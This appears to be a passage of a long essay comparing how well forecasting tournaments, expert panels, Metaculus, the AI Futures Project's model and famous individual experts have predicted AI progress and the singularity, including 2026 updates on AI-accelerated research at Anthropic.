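The institute's check covered 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including some on energy and weapons. On these questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The forecasters didn't underestimate technology in general, since both groups expected too much of green technology. For example, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

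Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Combining their forecasts helped a lot. The group median did somewhat better than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. The institute points out that many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which simple rules work well.

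The most important finding for the singularity is that forecasters' accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risk, so readers can't simply adopt the best forecasters' view of 2100.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports similar results for 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, who predicted at the start of 2025 what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecast for the hard mathematics test FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. They were slightly too optimistic about a programming test and much too cautious about a cybersecurity test. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, but the companies reached $30.4 billion.

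People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether high scores bring machines closer to doing every job. Tournaments are good at settling disagreements about test scores, but they can settle the other kind only when someone finds a near-term event that the two sides predict differently.

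The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, partly to look for such events. It also describes an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, and the superforecasters underestimated it the most. The best-calibrated forecasts came from the crowd on Metaculus and from Steinhardt, who knew the field, so general forecasting skill evidently doesn't make up for unfamiliarity with a fast-moving technology.

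### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the institute began the monthly surveys described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The respondents are computer scientists, economists, technologists and other experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The organizers can follow the same people over time and score their forecasts as events happen.

In the eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the panel gave its forecasts for AGI. AGI here means a commercial AI system that outperforms 90 percent of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a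 system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than unconditional dates would be. If the chance of AGI this century is 80 percent and half of that falls by 2050, the unconditional chance by 2050 is 40 percent. Experts put three-quarters of the conditional chance before 2065, which makes the unconditional chance by then 60 percent and puts the even-odds date around 2058. This is approximate, because medians of different people's answers don't combine exactly.

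The panel also estimated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-step scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave an 11 percent chance to level 10, the closest to a singularity, and superforecasters gave it 8.5 percent. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarizes the later, ninth wave, which was mostly about catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy.

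A panel vote gives a vague event a clear resolution rule, but it means that people are forecasting one another's opinions. The institute had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid", and the average answer from experts was 23 percent. It first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, then changed its wording after readers objected, as *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records. The two figures can differ widely. If everyone were certain that exactly 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid", the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

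### The panel's accuracy so far

Several of the panel's forecasts soon became outdated. In the spring of 2026, it predicted where METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI completes with 80 percent success, would stand at the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the wave opened. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On May 8, before the wave closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

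Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, scored more of these forecasts in October. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public predicted the slowest progress, while experts did somewhat better but still predicted too little. He had forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI had already reached 40 percent by the end of 2025, and it reached 94 percent by September 2026. On a set of hard programming problems, he forecast 23 percent by the end of 2026, well above the average, but AI reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

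Mathematics was the biggest surprise. The median expert had given a 60 percent chance that AI would at least help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI solved one, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. The question may not resolve until the solution is formally validated, which could take several years. If it resolves yes, the panel's forecast would get a respectable Brier score of 0.16, even though it did little to prepare anyone for a solution fourteen years before the deadline. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of such a solution by December 2027, which would get a much worse score of 0.86.

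These results are good evidence that the panel underestimated progress on tests, but weaker evidence about AI's effects outside the companies. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The panel's dates for AGI could still be about right if office work proves much harder to automate than mathematics.

The panel's superforecasters may have learned from their misses. In 2022 they expected slower progress than the experts did. By spring 2026 their median date for AGI was earlier, and they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks at 80 percent success by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

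### Metaculus

On Metaculus, anyone can submit probabilities and change them at any time, and the site combines them into a community forecast. The easier of its two main AGI questions is about a "weak" AGI, which has to pass several tests of language, reasoning and game-playing. The harder one adds a longer Turing test and requires the system to assemble a complicated model car.

On October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Hadshar recorded Metaculus medians of 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for the harder version. One team in the 2022 tournament noted that the date for weak AGI had moved six years earlier that year, and that the date for AGI had moved fifteen years earlier in recent months. By early 2025 the median for the harder question was around 2031, about nine years earlier than it had been little more than two years before. Because the medians move this quickly, anyone who quotes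 one should say when it was recorded.

When a crowd's forecast makes many small moves in one direction, the crowd may be reacting too slowly to evidence. A forecaster who expected new evidence to bring the date forward should have brought it forward already. But one long run of such moves doesn't prove a slow reaction, because a few real surprises in a row would look the same.

The rules may also make the forecast date later than the one that matters to readers. Robots are still clumsy compared with people, so AI could take over AI research before a machine can build a model car, as the harder question requires. The weak version could also resolve late, because it requires a system to learn an old Atari game that companies have little reason to teach their best models.

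AI has begun to beat people at forecasting on Metaculus, where an AI won the seasonal cup for the first time on September 5, 2026, and other AIs took second and fifth place. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a standard set of questions that Karger, Bastani and colleagues designed for scoring AI systems. In July, an analysis by the institute suggested that AI systems had caught up with superforecasters. They can now help with questions about the next few months, but they have no more of a track record at predicting AGI than people do.

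### How the AI Futures Project's model works

The AI Futures Project is the group behind AI 2027, the April 2025 scenario that Pinker criticized. Its forecasters don't only state a date. They combine their judgment with a model, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced in December 2025. In outline, the calculation goes like this:

1. The forecasters project how much computing power and how many human researchers the leading company will have.
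2. They estimate how capable AI must be to become an "automated coder". At that point, the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
3. They estimate how AI's research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, improves. When AI has enough of it, the company reaches a "superhuman AI researcher" and could do without its human researchers altogether.
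4. At each moment, the model combines human work, AI work and computing power into a speed of research, and allows for ideas getting harder to find.
5. Faster research produces better AI, which speeds up the next round.

The forecasters then run the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, which produces a spread of dates. The last two steps have the same feedback as the growth equation behind Good's argument, but the model also covers the period before full automation, when people still do much of the work.

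The first version used METR's time horizon to decide when coding would be fully automated. The result depends heavily on how quickly that horizon doubles. Suppose AI can now do three-hour tasks and needs to do tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year. That takes a little over nine doublings. If each takes seven months, AI gets there in about five and a half years. If each takes four months, it gets there in about three years. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, it gets there in about two years.

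Critics asked why AI 2027 didn't use a plain exponential, which would have put its dates years later. The forecasters replied that the trend had sped up since 2024 and might keep accelerating, and that AI would speed up research before fully automating it. All three claims are reasonable, but each is a judgment that makes the date earlier.

Another reader objected that the model required AI to do tasks that were too long. An engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on software does about ten years of it, so a system that could reliably do ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. One possible answer is that the tasks in such tests are tidier than real work, and a system may need to master very long tidy tasks before it can manage shorter messy ones. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had rebuilt the model around other evidence, including how much AI increases researchers' productivity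 and AI companies' revenue.

The group's dates have moved in both directions.

| Time | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the single most likely year for AI to automate coding and take over its own development |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding comes three to five years later than in the old model, and superintelligence around 2034 |
| Early 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, moves his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
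| August 2026 | Dates become slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

The 2034 figure comes from The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*, and the change in early 2026 comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The rows cover different milestones, so they don't form a single series.

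### The November 2026 update

The latest change came mainly from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on November 5 after studying internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

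In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez writes that METR looked at test scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three that were better than any the public had seen. Around October 2025, the scores began rising about twice as fast. METR ruled out more computing power as the explanation. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could have sustained it for so long.

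Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted METR's figures into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Crediting AI with 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same result, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. They stress that this is much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. If staff and computing power each contributed half of progress on a logarithmic scale, staff would have to become almost three times as productive to produce a 1.7-fold speed-up.

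Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November 2026 below 4 percent. If METR is right, that forecast scores at least 0.92, about as bad as the superforecasters' score on the Olympiad. In that case, people who had thought about an intelligence explosion for years and built a detailed model of one still underestimated the pace of progress.

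The group then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising productivity gain from each point on a general index of AI ability | July to December 2027 |
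| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that software alone can cause an explosion | During 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of their productivity exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Eli Lifland's median had been roughly 2030, about three years later. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

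METR's report also led others to expect faster progress. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

### Doubts about the new dates

METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the material METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR also acknowledged that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check it, so they have to trust METR's judgment on the 80 percent figure. One reason to do so is that METR went further than Anthropic, which had said in August that it didn't believe its models were yet doubling the pace of progress.

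The estimate is also very uncertain. If the true acceleration is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, and AI causes 80 percent of it, the AI-driven speed-up is only about 1.23. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The six methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most of them start from Anthropic's data or METR's estimate and would share any mistake there. The earliest date, February 2027, is the least secure. To get it, the group discarded every run that didn't match the new speed-up, which must have been the great majority. The remaining runs may match because they are accurate, or because they contain unusual values that happen to give the right speed in November. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the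 dates became later. Lifland and colleagues admit they don't yet know why their model was wrong, and they didn't adopt February as their forecast.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks the change is in the right direction but that some people have gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent. He also criticizes people who changed their minds only after METR's report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing much the same acceleration for months.

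Gary Marcus dismissed the original AI 2027 scenario as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". The group's best reply is that it makes predictions people can check and then checks them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. Progress was too slow to match the scenario, but the scenario was much closer than most forecasts of the time. By November, the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. The two findings are compatible because the first measures how far AI has come and the second measures how much AI is now speeding up its own development.

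Critics also point to how often the group changes its dates. Forecasts should change when the evidence does, and the group has moved its dates later as well as earlier. But a date that can move by three years within three months is a poor basis for a plan that works only if the date is right. Mowshowitz therefore recommends being ready both for superintelligence in 2027 and for it not arriving then.

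The forecast can be tested at the end of 2027, unless companies or governments slow AI down, in which case it doesn't apply. Somebody will also have to judge whether a company could do without its researchers. Even if the answer is clear, the forecasters' scores won't differ by much. If no such system exists by then, a person who said 60 percent will score 0.36 and a person who said 45 percent will score 0.20. If one does exist, they will score 0.16 and 0.30.

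## How named experts' opinions compare with systematic forecasts

By January 2028, anyone will be able to check the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027. Most of the people who answered IEEE Spectrum in 2008 gave no date, or one they are unlikely to live to see, so they will never face such a check. But a survey of prominent experts also records things that a forecasting tournament can miss.

### The methods side by side

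| | IEEE Spectrum's luminaries, 2008 | Executives' declarations, 2026 | AI Impacts surveys | Tournaments and expert panels | AI Futures Project's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Ten people the editors chose | Executives with a large audience | Recent authors at leading AI conferences, of whom 10 to 21% answered | Experts, plus people with good forecasting records | A small team |
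| The question | Loose, so respondents defined the singularity themselves | Usually none | Fixed wording, which strongly affects the answers | An event, a deadline and a way to judge it | Defined milestones, some hard to observe |
| Probabilities | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scoring | Possible for very few answers | Hardly possible | Possible for the group | Possible for each person, once questions resolve | Possible, and the team grades itself |
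| Updates | None | Whenever the speaker likes | Four waves in eight years | Within months | Every few months |
| Interests | Reputations, and companies for some | Very large investments | Careers in AI | Prizes and reputations, and careers in AI for some | A reputation for early warnings |
| Reasons on record | Yes, briefly | Sometimes, as in Clark's lecture | Rarely | Yes, in written arguments | Yes, as assumptions and equations |

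Surveys of researchers are best for measuring how common a view is and whether it is changing, while forecasting tournaments are best for finding out who was right. A model lets a reader change one assumption and see how far the predicted date moves.

Surveys of well-known experts preserve the reasons behind predictions better than systematic forecasts do, and those reasons matter when the evidence changes. Suppose two researchers both expect human-level AI in 2045, one because computing power is scarce and the other because a key idea is missing. If chips suddenly became ten times cheaper, only the first would have a good reason to choose an earlier date, but someone who knew only their dates couldn't tell which researcher that was.

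Hawkins and Moore both rejected the singularity in 2008, but for different reasons, which a median forecast date would not have shown. Hawkins thought growth would run out of resources, and Moore thought machines would lack what evolution had given the human body. Both objections are still useful. Researchers now argue about whether automated AI research will run short of chips, and robots still can't do everything a 6-year-old's hands can.

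Editors can also steer the answers without meaning to. The respondents in IEEE Spectrum's 2017 survey were writing for a special issue on the benefits of building an artificial brain, as Crowder noted. They included the chief architect of Watson, an AI system that IBM was selling. The wording of survey questions can also steer answers, but organizers can test its effect by giving different versions to different people.

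### The 2008 answers with hindsight

IEEE Spectrum asked the luminaries how long Moore's law would continue. This was the most exact question in the survey, but judging the answers still requires a rule for what counts as continuing. Suppose the answer was ten more years, which would be 2018. If the law requires transistor counts to double every two years, that was too long. At that rate from 2008, Nvidia's largest chip would have had about 45 billion transistors by 2018, but it had 21 billion. Moore himself acknowledged a slowdown in 2015, according to Smithsonian's *What Will Be the Next Big Thing*. If the law only requires transistor counts to keep growing exponentially, it still held in 2018.

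The table covers other predictions from Zorpette and Horgan's special report, including some from its longer articles.

| Prediction | When people can judge it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On current trends, supercomputers will exceed 10 quadrillion operations a second within a decade (Horgan) | 2018 | True since 2011 |
| People will become freer, better educated and smarter, "exponentially so" (Rodgers) | No date given | Mostly wrong so far |
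| No machine with humanlike cognition and consciousness before 2030 (Brooks) | 2030 | Open |
| A singularity by 2030, or Vinge would be surprised | End of 2030 | Open |
| A singularity within 70 years (Casti, Hahn and Fruchterman) | By 2078 | Open |
| Probably no singularity for a couple of centuries (Hofstadter) | About 2200, or sooner if one happens | Open, though Hofstadter has abandoned it |
| No singularity, ever (Hawkins) | Only if one happens | Open |

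Rodgers was right that education would spread. But the monitoring group Freedom House counted more countries losing freedom than gaining it in every year from 2006 through 2024, and average scores on intelligence tests have stopped rising in several rich countries. Pinker said in 2008 that there was no reason to believe in a coming singularity. Later events can't directly refute this, because it is a claim about the evidence at the time.

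A prediction can have a date and still be hard to judge. Gerry Rubin, who directed a brain-research center, told Zorpette and Horgan's magazine that solving the fruit-fly brain was a 20-year problem. In 2024 scientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons, but they still can't fully explain how the wiring produces the fly's behavior. Whether Rubin is right in 2028 will depend on what counts as "solving" the brain.

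The luminaries' answers about machine consciousness have the same problem. In Zorpette and Horgan, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed testing a machine for consciousness by having it concisely describe what is happening in a picture. They thought no program came close to passing. AI models now do this routinely, yet few people conclude that they are conscious. Under Koch and Tononi's own theory, consciousness depends on how a system integrates information, so a good description is at most indirect evidence of it.

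Hawkins's forecast of "never" can be proved wrong but not right, because a singularity could always come later. Each year without one is still slight evidence for his forecast. Suppose someone in 2008 gave a 50 percent chance to "never" and spread the other 50 percent evenly over the next hundred years. After eighteen years without a singularity, the chance of "never" should rise to about 55 percent. That calculation leaves out the progress of AI, which is evidence against "never."

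A prediction that the singularity will happen "someday" has the opposite weakness, because it can be proved right but never wrong. A skeptic who wants to be accountable can give a probability for each of several dates, such as 1 percent by 2030 and 5 percent by 2050. Forecasters can then score each estimate once its date passes.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines 257 predictions about AI published since 1950, 95 of which gave a time for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when a person gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between the dates were common.

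Armstrong and Sotala then checked two popular beliefs about such predictions. The first, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, seems to be false. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the person's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it. The second, that people always predict AI is about twenty years away, has some support. Thirty-four of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, and 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern.

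Another often-cited finding of the study, that experts' dates look the same as everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column taken to identify experts recorded how people had reached their predictions. One option was "expert authority", which could mean an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. Kurzweil, Brooks and Good each appeared in both the "expert" and "non-expert" groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by each person's field.

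| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the numbers are small. People working on AGI expected it soonest, which could mean that they knew more or that only optimists choose such work. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* lists this career choice as a plausible source of bias, along with optimistic predictions being more likely to be published. The database also seems to count Michie's whole 1970s survey as one prediction, which gives its many cautious answers little weight.

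Always answering "twenty years" is a poor way to forecast AI, but it can produce a good date. Someone who gave the usual 16 to 25 years in 2012 was predicting AI between 2028 and 2037, which now looks quite reasonable, but the same answer in 1960 was badly wrong. To tell luck from knowledge, a reader needs to know what the person based the date on and what would have changed it.

### Tetlock's experts

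The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert prediction, which he described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Over about two decades, 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living gave more than 82,000 probability estimates, typically of whether something would stay the same, increase or decrease. On average, their estimates were roughly as accurate as giving each outcome the same chance, and less accurate than simple statistical rules. Specialists did about as well outside their own subject as within it.

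How people thought mattered more for accuracy than their credentials. Tetlock found that "foxes", who combined many smaller ideas and doubted themselves, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big idea. The experts journalists consulted most often tended to be less accurate than obscure ones, partly because confident people with a simple story make better guests.

Tetlock's results are a good reason not to treat fame as evidence of forecasting skill, and editors choose luminaries largely for their fame. But he studied political and economic questions, usually with horizons of ten years or less, and didn't test whether a famous engineer can predict the future of engineering. His results are also averages, so they don't mean that Pinker or Moore was wrong about the singularity.

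### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil is close to a pure hedgehog, since he explains the history of technology with a single law. He has also made an unusual number of dated predictions, including long lists for 2009 and 2019 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In his 2010 review, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he graded the 147 predictions for 2009 himself and counted 127 as correct or essentially correct. Luu notes in *futurist predictions* that people often repeat the resulting 86 percent figure.

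Independent graders were much less generous. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them. A second group of volunteers assessed them separately. Another 34 volunteers judged 105 statements from the predictions for 2019, and Slashdot reported the results in *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

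| Grader | Year | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The figures depend on how people divide the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would remain mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, so half of the forecast counted as correct because local roads had stayed as they were. On the other hand, several of his misses for 2019 came from one mistake about virtual reality. He expected convincing three-dimensional calls and artificial touch, and when the technology fell short, all the predictions that relied on it failed.

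The percentages are also meaningless without some measure of difficulty. Luu credits the economist Bryan Caplan with a perfect record, mostly from making cautious predictions and betting against other people's bad ones. Kurzweil's predictions were much bolder, so his 42 percent may reflect more foresight than a cautious person's 90 percent. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) thought Kurzweil had done surprisingly well but had graded himself very inaccurately.

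Kurzweil had reasons to judge himself generously. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out that his businesses depended on his vision being credible. Singularity University, which he helped found, charged executives $15,000 for nine days of training.

Some of Kurzweil's errors were also errors of timing, because what he predicted happened later than he expected. Live captions and translation apps became good enough for ordinary use only around the end of the 2010s. Most classes and meetings were still in person in 2019, and it was the pandemic, not his law of accelerating returns, that made online ones normal for a while in 2020. His predictions were generally more accurate for software than for hardware and the human body. If that pattern continues, his date for machines that can pass as human deserves more trust than his date for people merging with them.

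### Brooks's yearly scorecard

Brooks has a better system than Kurzweil's. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that each event would happen "no earlier than" or "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050. Anyone can check that last kind of prediction in 2050, whereas a prediction of "never" can't be confirmed.

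In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well, though he had been "a little too optimistic". In 2018 he had expected the next big thing in AI to come from already published research and to gain general acceptance between 2023 and 2027. Language models fit that description, although he admits he had no idea what the next big thing would be. He also admits that he failed to foresee the success of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years.

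In the latest edition, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from July, Brooks (2026) judged seven more predictions before their deadlines and left 19 open. One of the seven was that driverless taxis wouldn't operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo expected to reach about ten by the end of 2026, and he saw no way for it to reach five times as many in the following year.

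Brooks admirably makes his scorecard public, but he grades it himself. He had also predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would pick passengers up wherever they choose before 2032. Waymo arguably offers this already. Brooks argues that such services aren't what the industry promised, because remote staff can give the cars instructions and other workers close doors that passengers leave open. He calls such cases "hemming and hawing" and wants credit for his predictions about them. Yet he agreed to count Waymo's service toward the 50 cities, where it couldn't hurt his score. An independent judge would probably have applied the same rule to both predictions.

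"No earlier than" predictions are also easy to get right, since most new technologies arrive late. A person could build an excellent record by predicting that nothing will happen for ten years. Brooks took more risk when he gave both an earliest and a latest date, as he did for the next big thing in AI.

Brooks's choice of questions may matter even more. His 2018 list covers robot hands, home robots and package delivery, where progress has been slow, but not mathematics, programming or the automation of AI research, where it has been fastest. He could therefore be right about nearly everything on the list and still be surprised by an intelligence explosion. His boldest predictions are relevant to the singularity, though. He expects no robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as a 6-year-old does before 2050.

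### What counts as expertise

Psychological research summarized by Armstrong and Sotala suggests that experts' judgments are reliable when the task repeats, the experts soon learn whether they were right, and they can break the problem into parts. Predicting the singularity meets few of these conditions. The singularity would happen only once, and most people who predict its date will wait decades to find out whether they were right.

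Armstrong and Sotala distinguish the parts of AI development that take hard work from those that take insight, which are harder to predict. Managers can estimate fairly well how long a large project will take, at least if they aren't working on it themselves, but nobody knows when someone will have a new idea. Their example of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers from 1859. They guessed from its age that a solution probably wasn't close. A proof made with AI followed in November 2026, fourteen years after their paper. People who extend trends have a chance of dating AGI if it needs only more chips and engineering, but not if it needs a new insight.

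Forecasters now get some feedback, because new models come out every few months and researchers test them at once. An expert who predicts next year's test scores can learn from the result. But forecasters can't learn from this practice how a hospital will use a superhuman researcher, or whether the public would allow it. The relevant experts on those questions include people who run hospitals, factories and governments.

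Surveys of experts are easy to improve by asking each person about the part of the problem they know. In 2018 Brooks almost predicted that the price of Bitcoin would fall to $200, but he left the prediction out because he knew nothing about cryptocurrency prices. Bitcoin has not come close to $200 since. By the same logic, a better survey in 2008 would have asked Moore mainly about chips.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that technical knowledge settles much less of the debate than politicians assume. They separate "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, from "skeptics", who doubt it. The two camps disagree about whether intelligence requires biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether technological progress keeps accelerating. Fisher and Severini think people answer these questions mainly from their beliefs about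 history and technological change. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, who attributed the split between optimists and pessimists about AI to temperament and described himself as "mildly depressed".

They therefore want a wider range of people to count as experts. Their argument is convincing for the effects of AI on society, because engineers have no special knowledge of how institutions change. It is weaker for AI research. Since they wrote, METR has measured how much faster Anthropic is improving its models, and a historian's opinion can't replace that kind of evidence. Whether intelligence requires biology also matters less now that machines can prove theorems and write software.

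Knowledge of history doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. Fisher and Severini describe the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling and extended the pattern to technology and then to thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, but it didn't. A wider range of experts would bring more arguments, but someone would still have to check which experts predict well.

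### Why the forecasters' misses don't vindicate the luminaries

Systematic forecasters have predicted recent AI progress poorly, from the mathematics Olympiad to the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic. These failures alone do not show that careful methods add nothing or that famous people's opinions are just as reliable.

Most of the forecasters erred by expecting too little progress, and the skeptics of 2008 expected even less. In 2022 superforecasters gave AGI a 20.5 percent chance by 2050. That may prove much too low, but it is far more consistent with the progress since then than Hofstadter's estimate of a couple of centuries. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the superforecasters had fourteen more years of evidence. They also changed their dates within a few years, whereas most of the named experts never had to give another forecast.

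In 2008, Casti, Hahn and Fruchterman expected a singularity within 70 years, a forecast compatible with either rapid progress or almost none by 2026. Fast progress makes their forecast more likely to come true, but it doesn't show that they foresaw that progress.

If enough people give opinions, someone will turn out to be right. Suppose ten people had guessed at random in 2008 whether machines would match humans by 2030, and whether runaway growth would follow. With four possible pairs of answers, the chance that at least one person would guess the right pair is 1 − (3/4)^10, or about 94 percent. Identifying that person afterward would not show that they had skill. To learn whether well-known experts predict well, researchers would have to choose them in advance and score all of them, including those since forgotten.

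Kurzweil is the hardest to dismiss because he chose 2029 decades ago and kept to it while most experts expected a much longer wait. That date now looks better than nearly any survey median from the time. But in the same years he was just as confident about virtual reality, and most of his predictions for 2019 failed, so a reader in 1999 had no reliable way to know which of his dates to believe.
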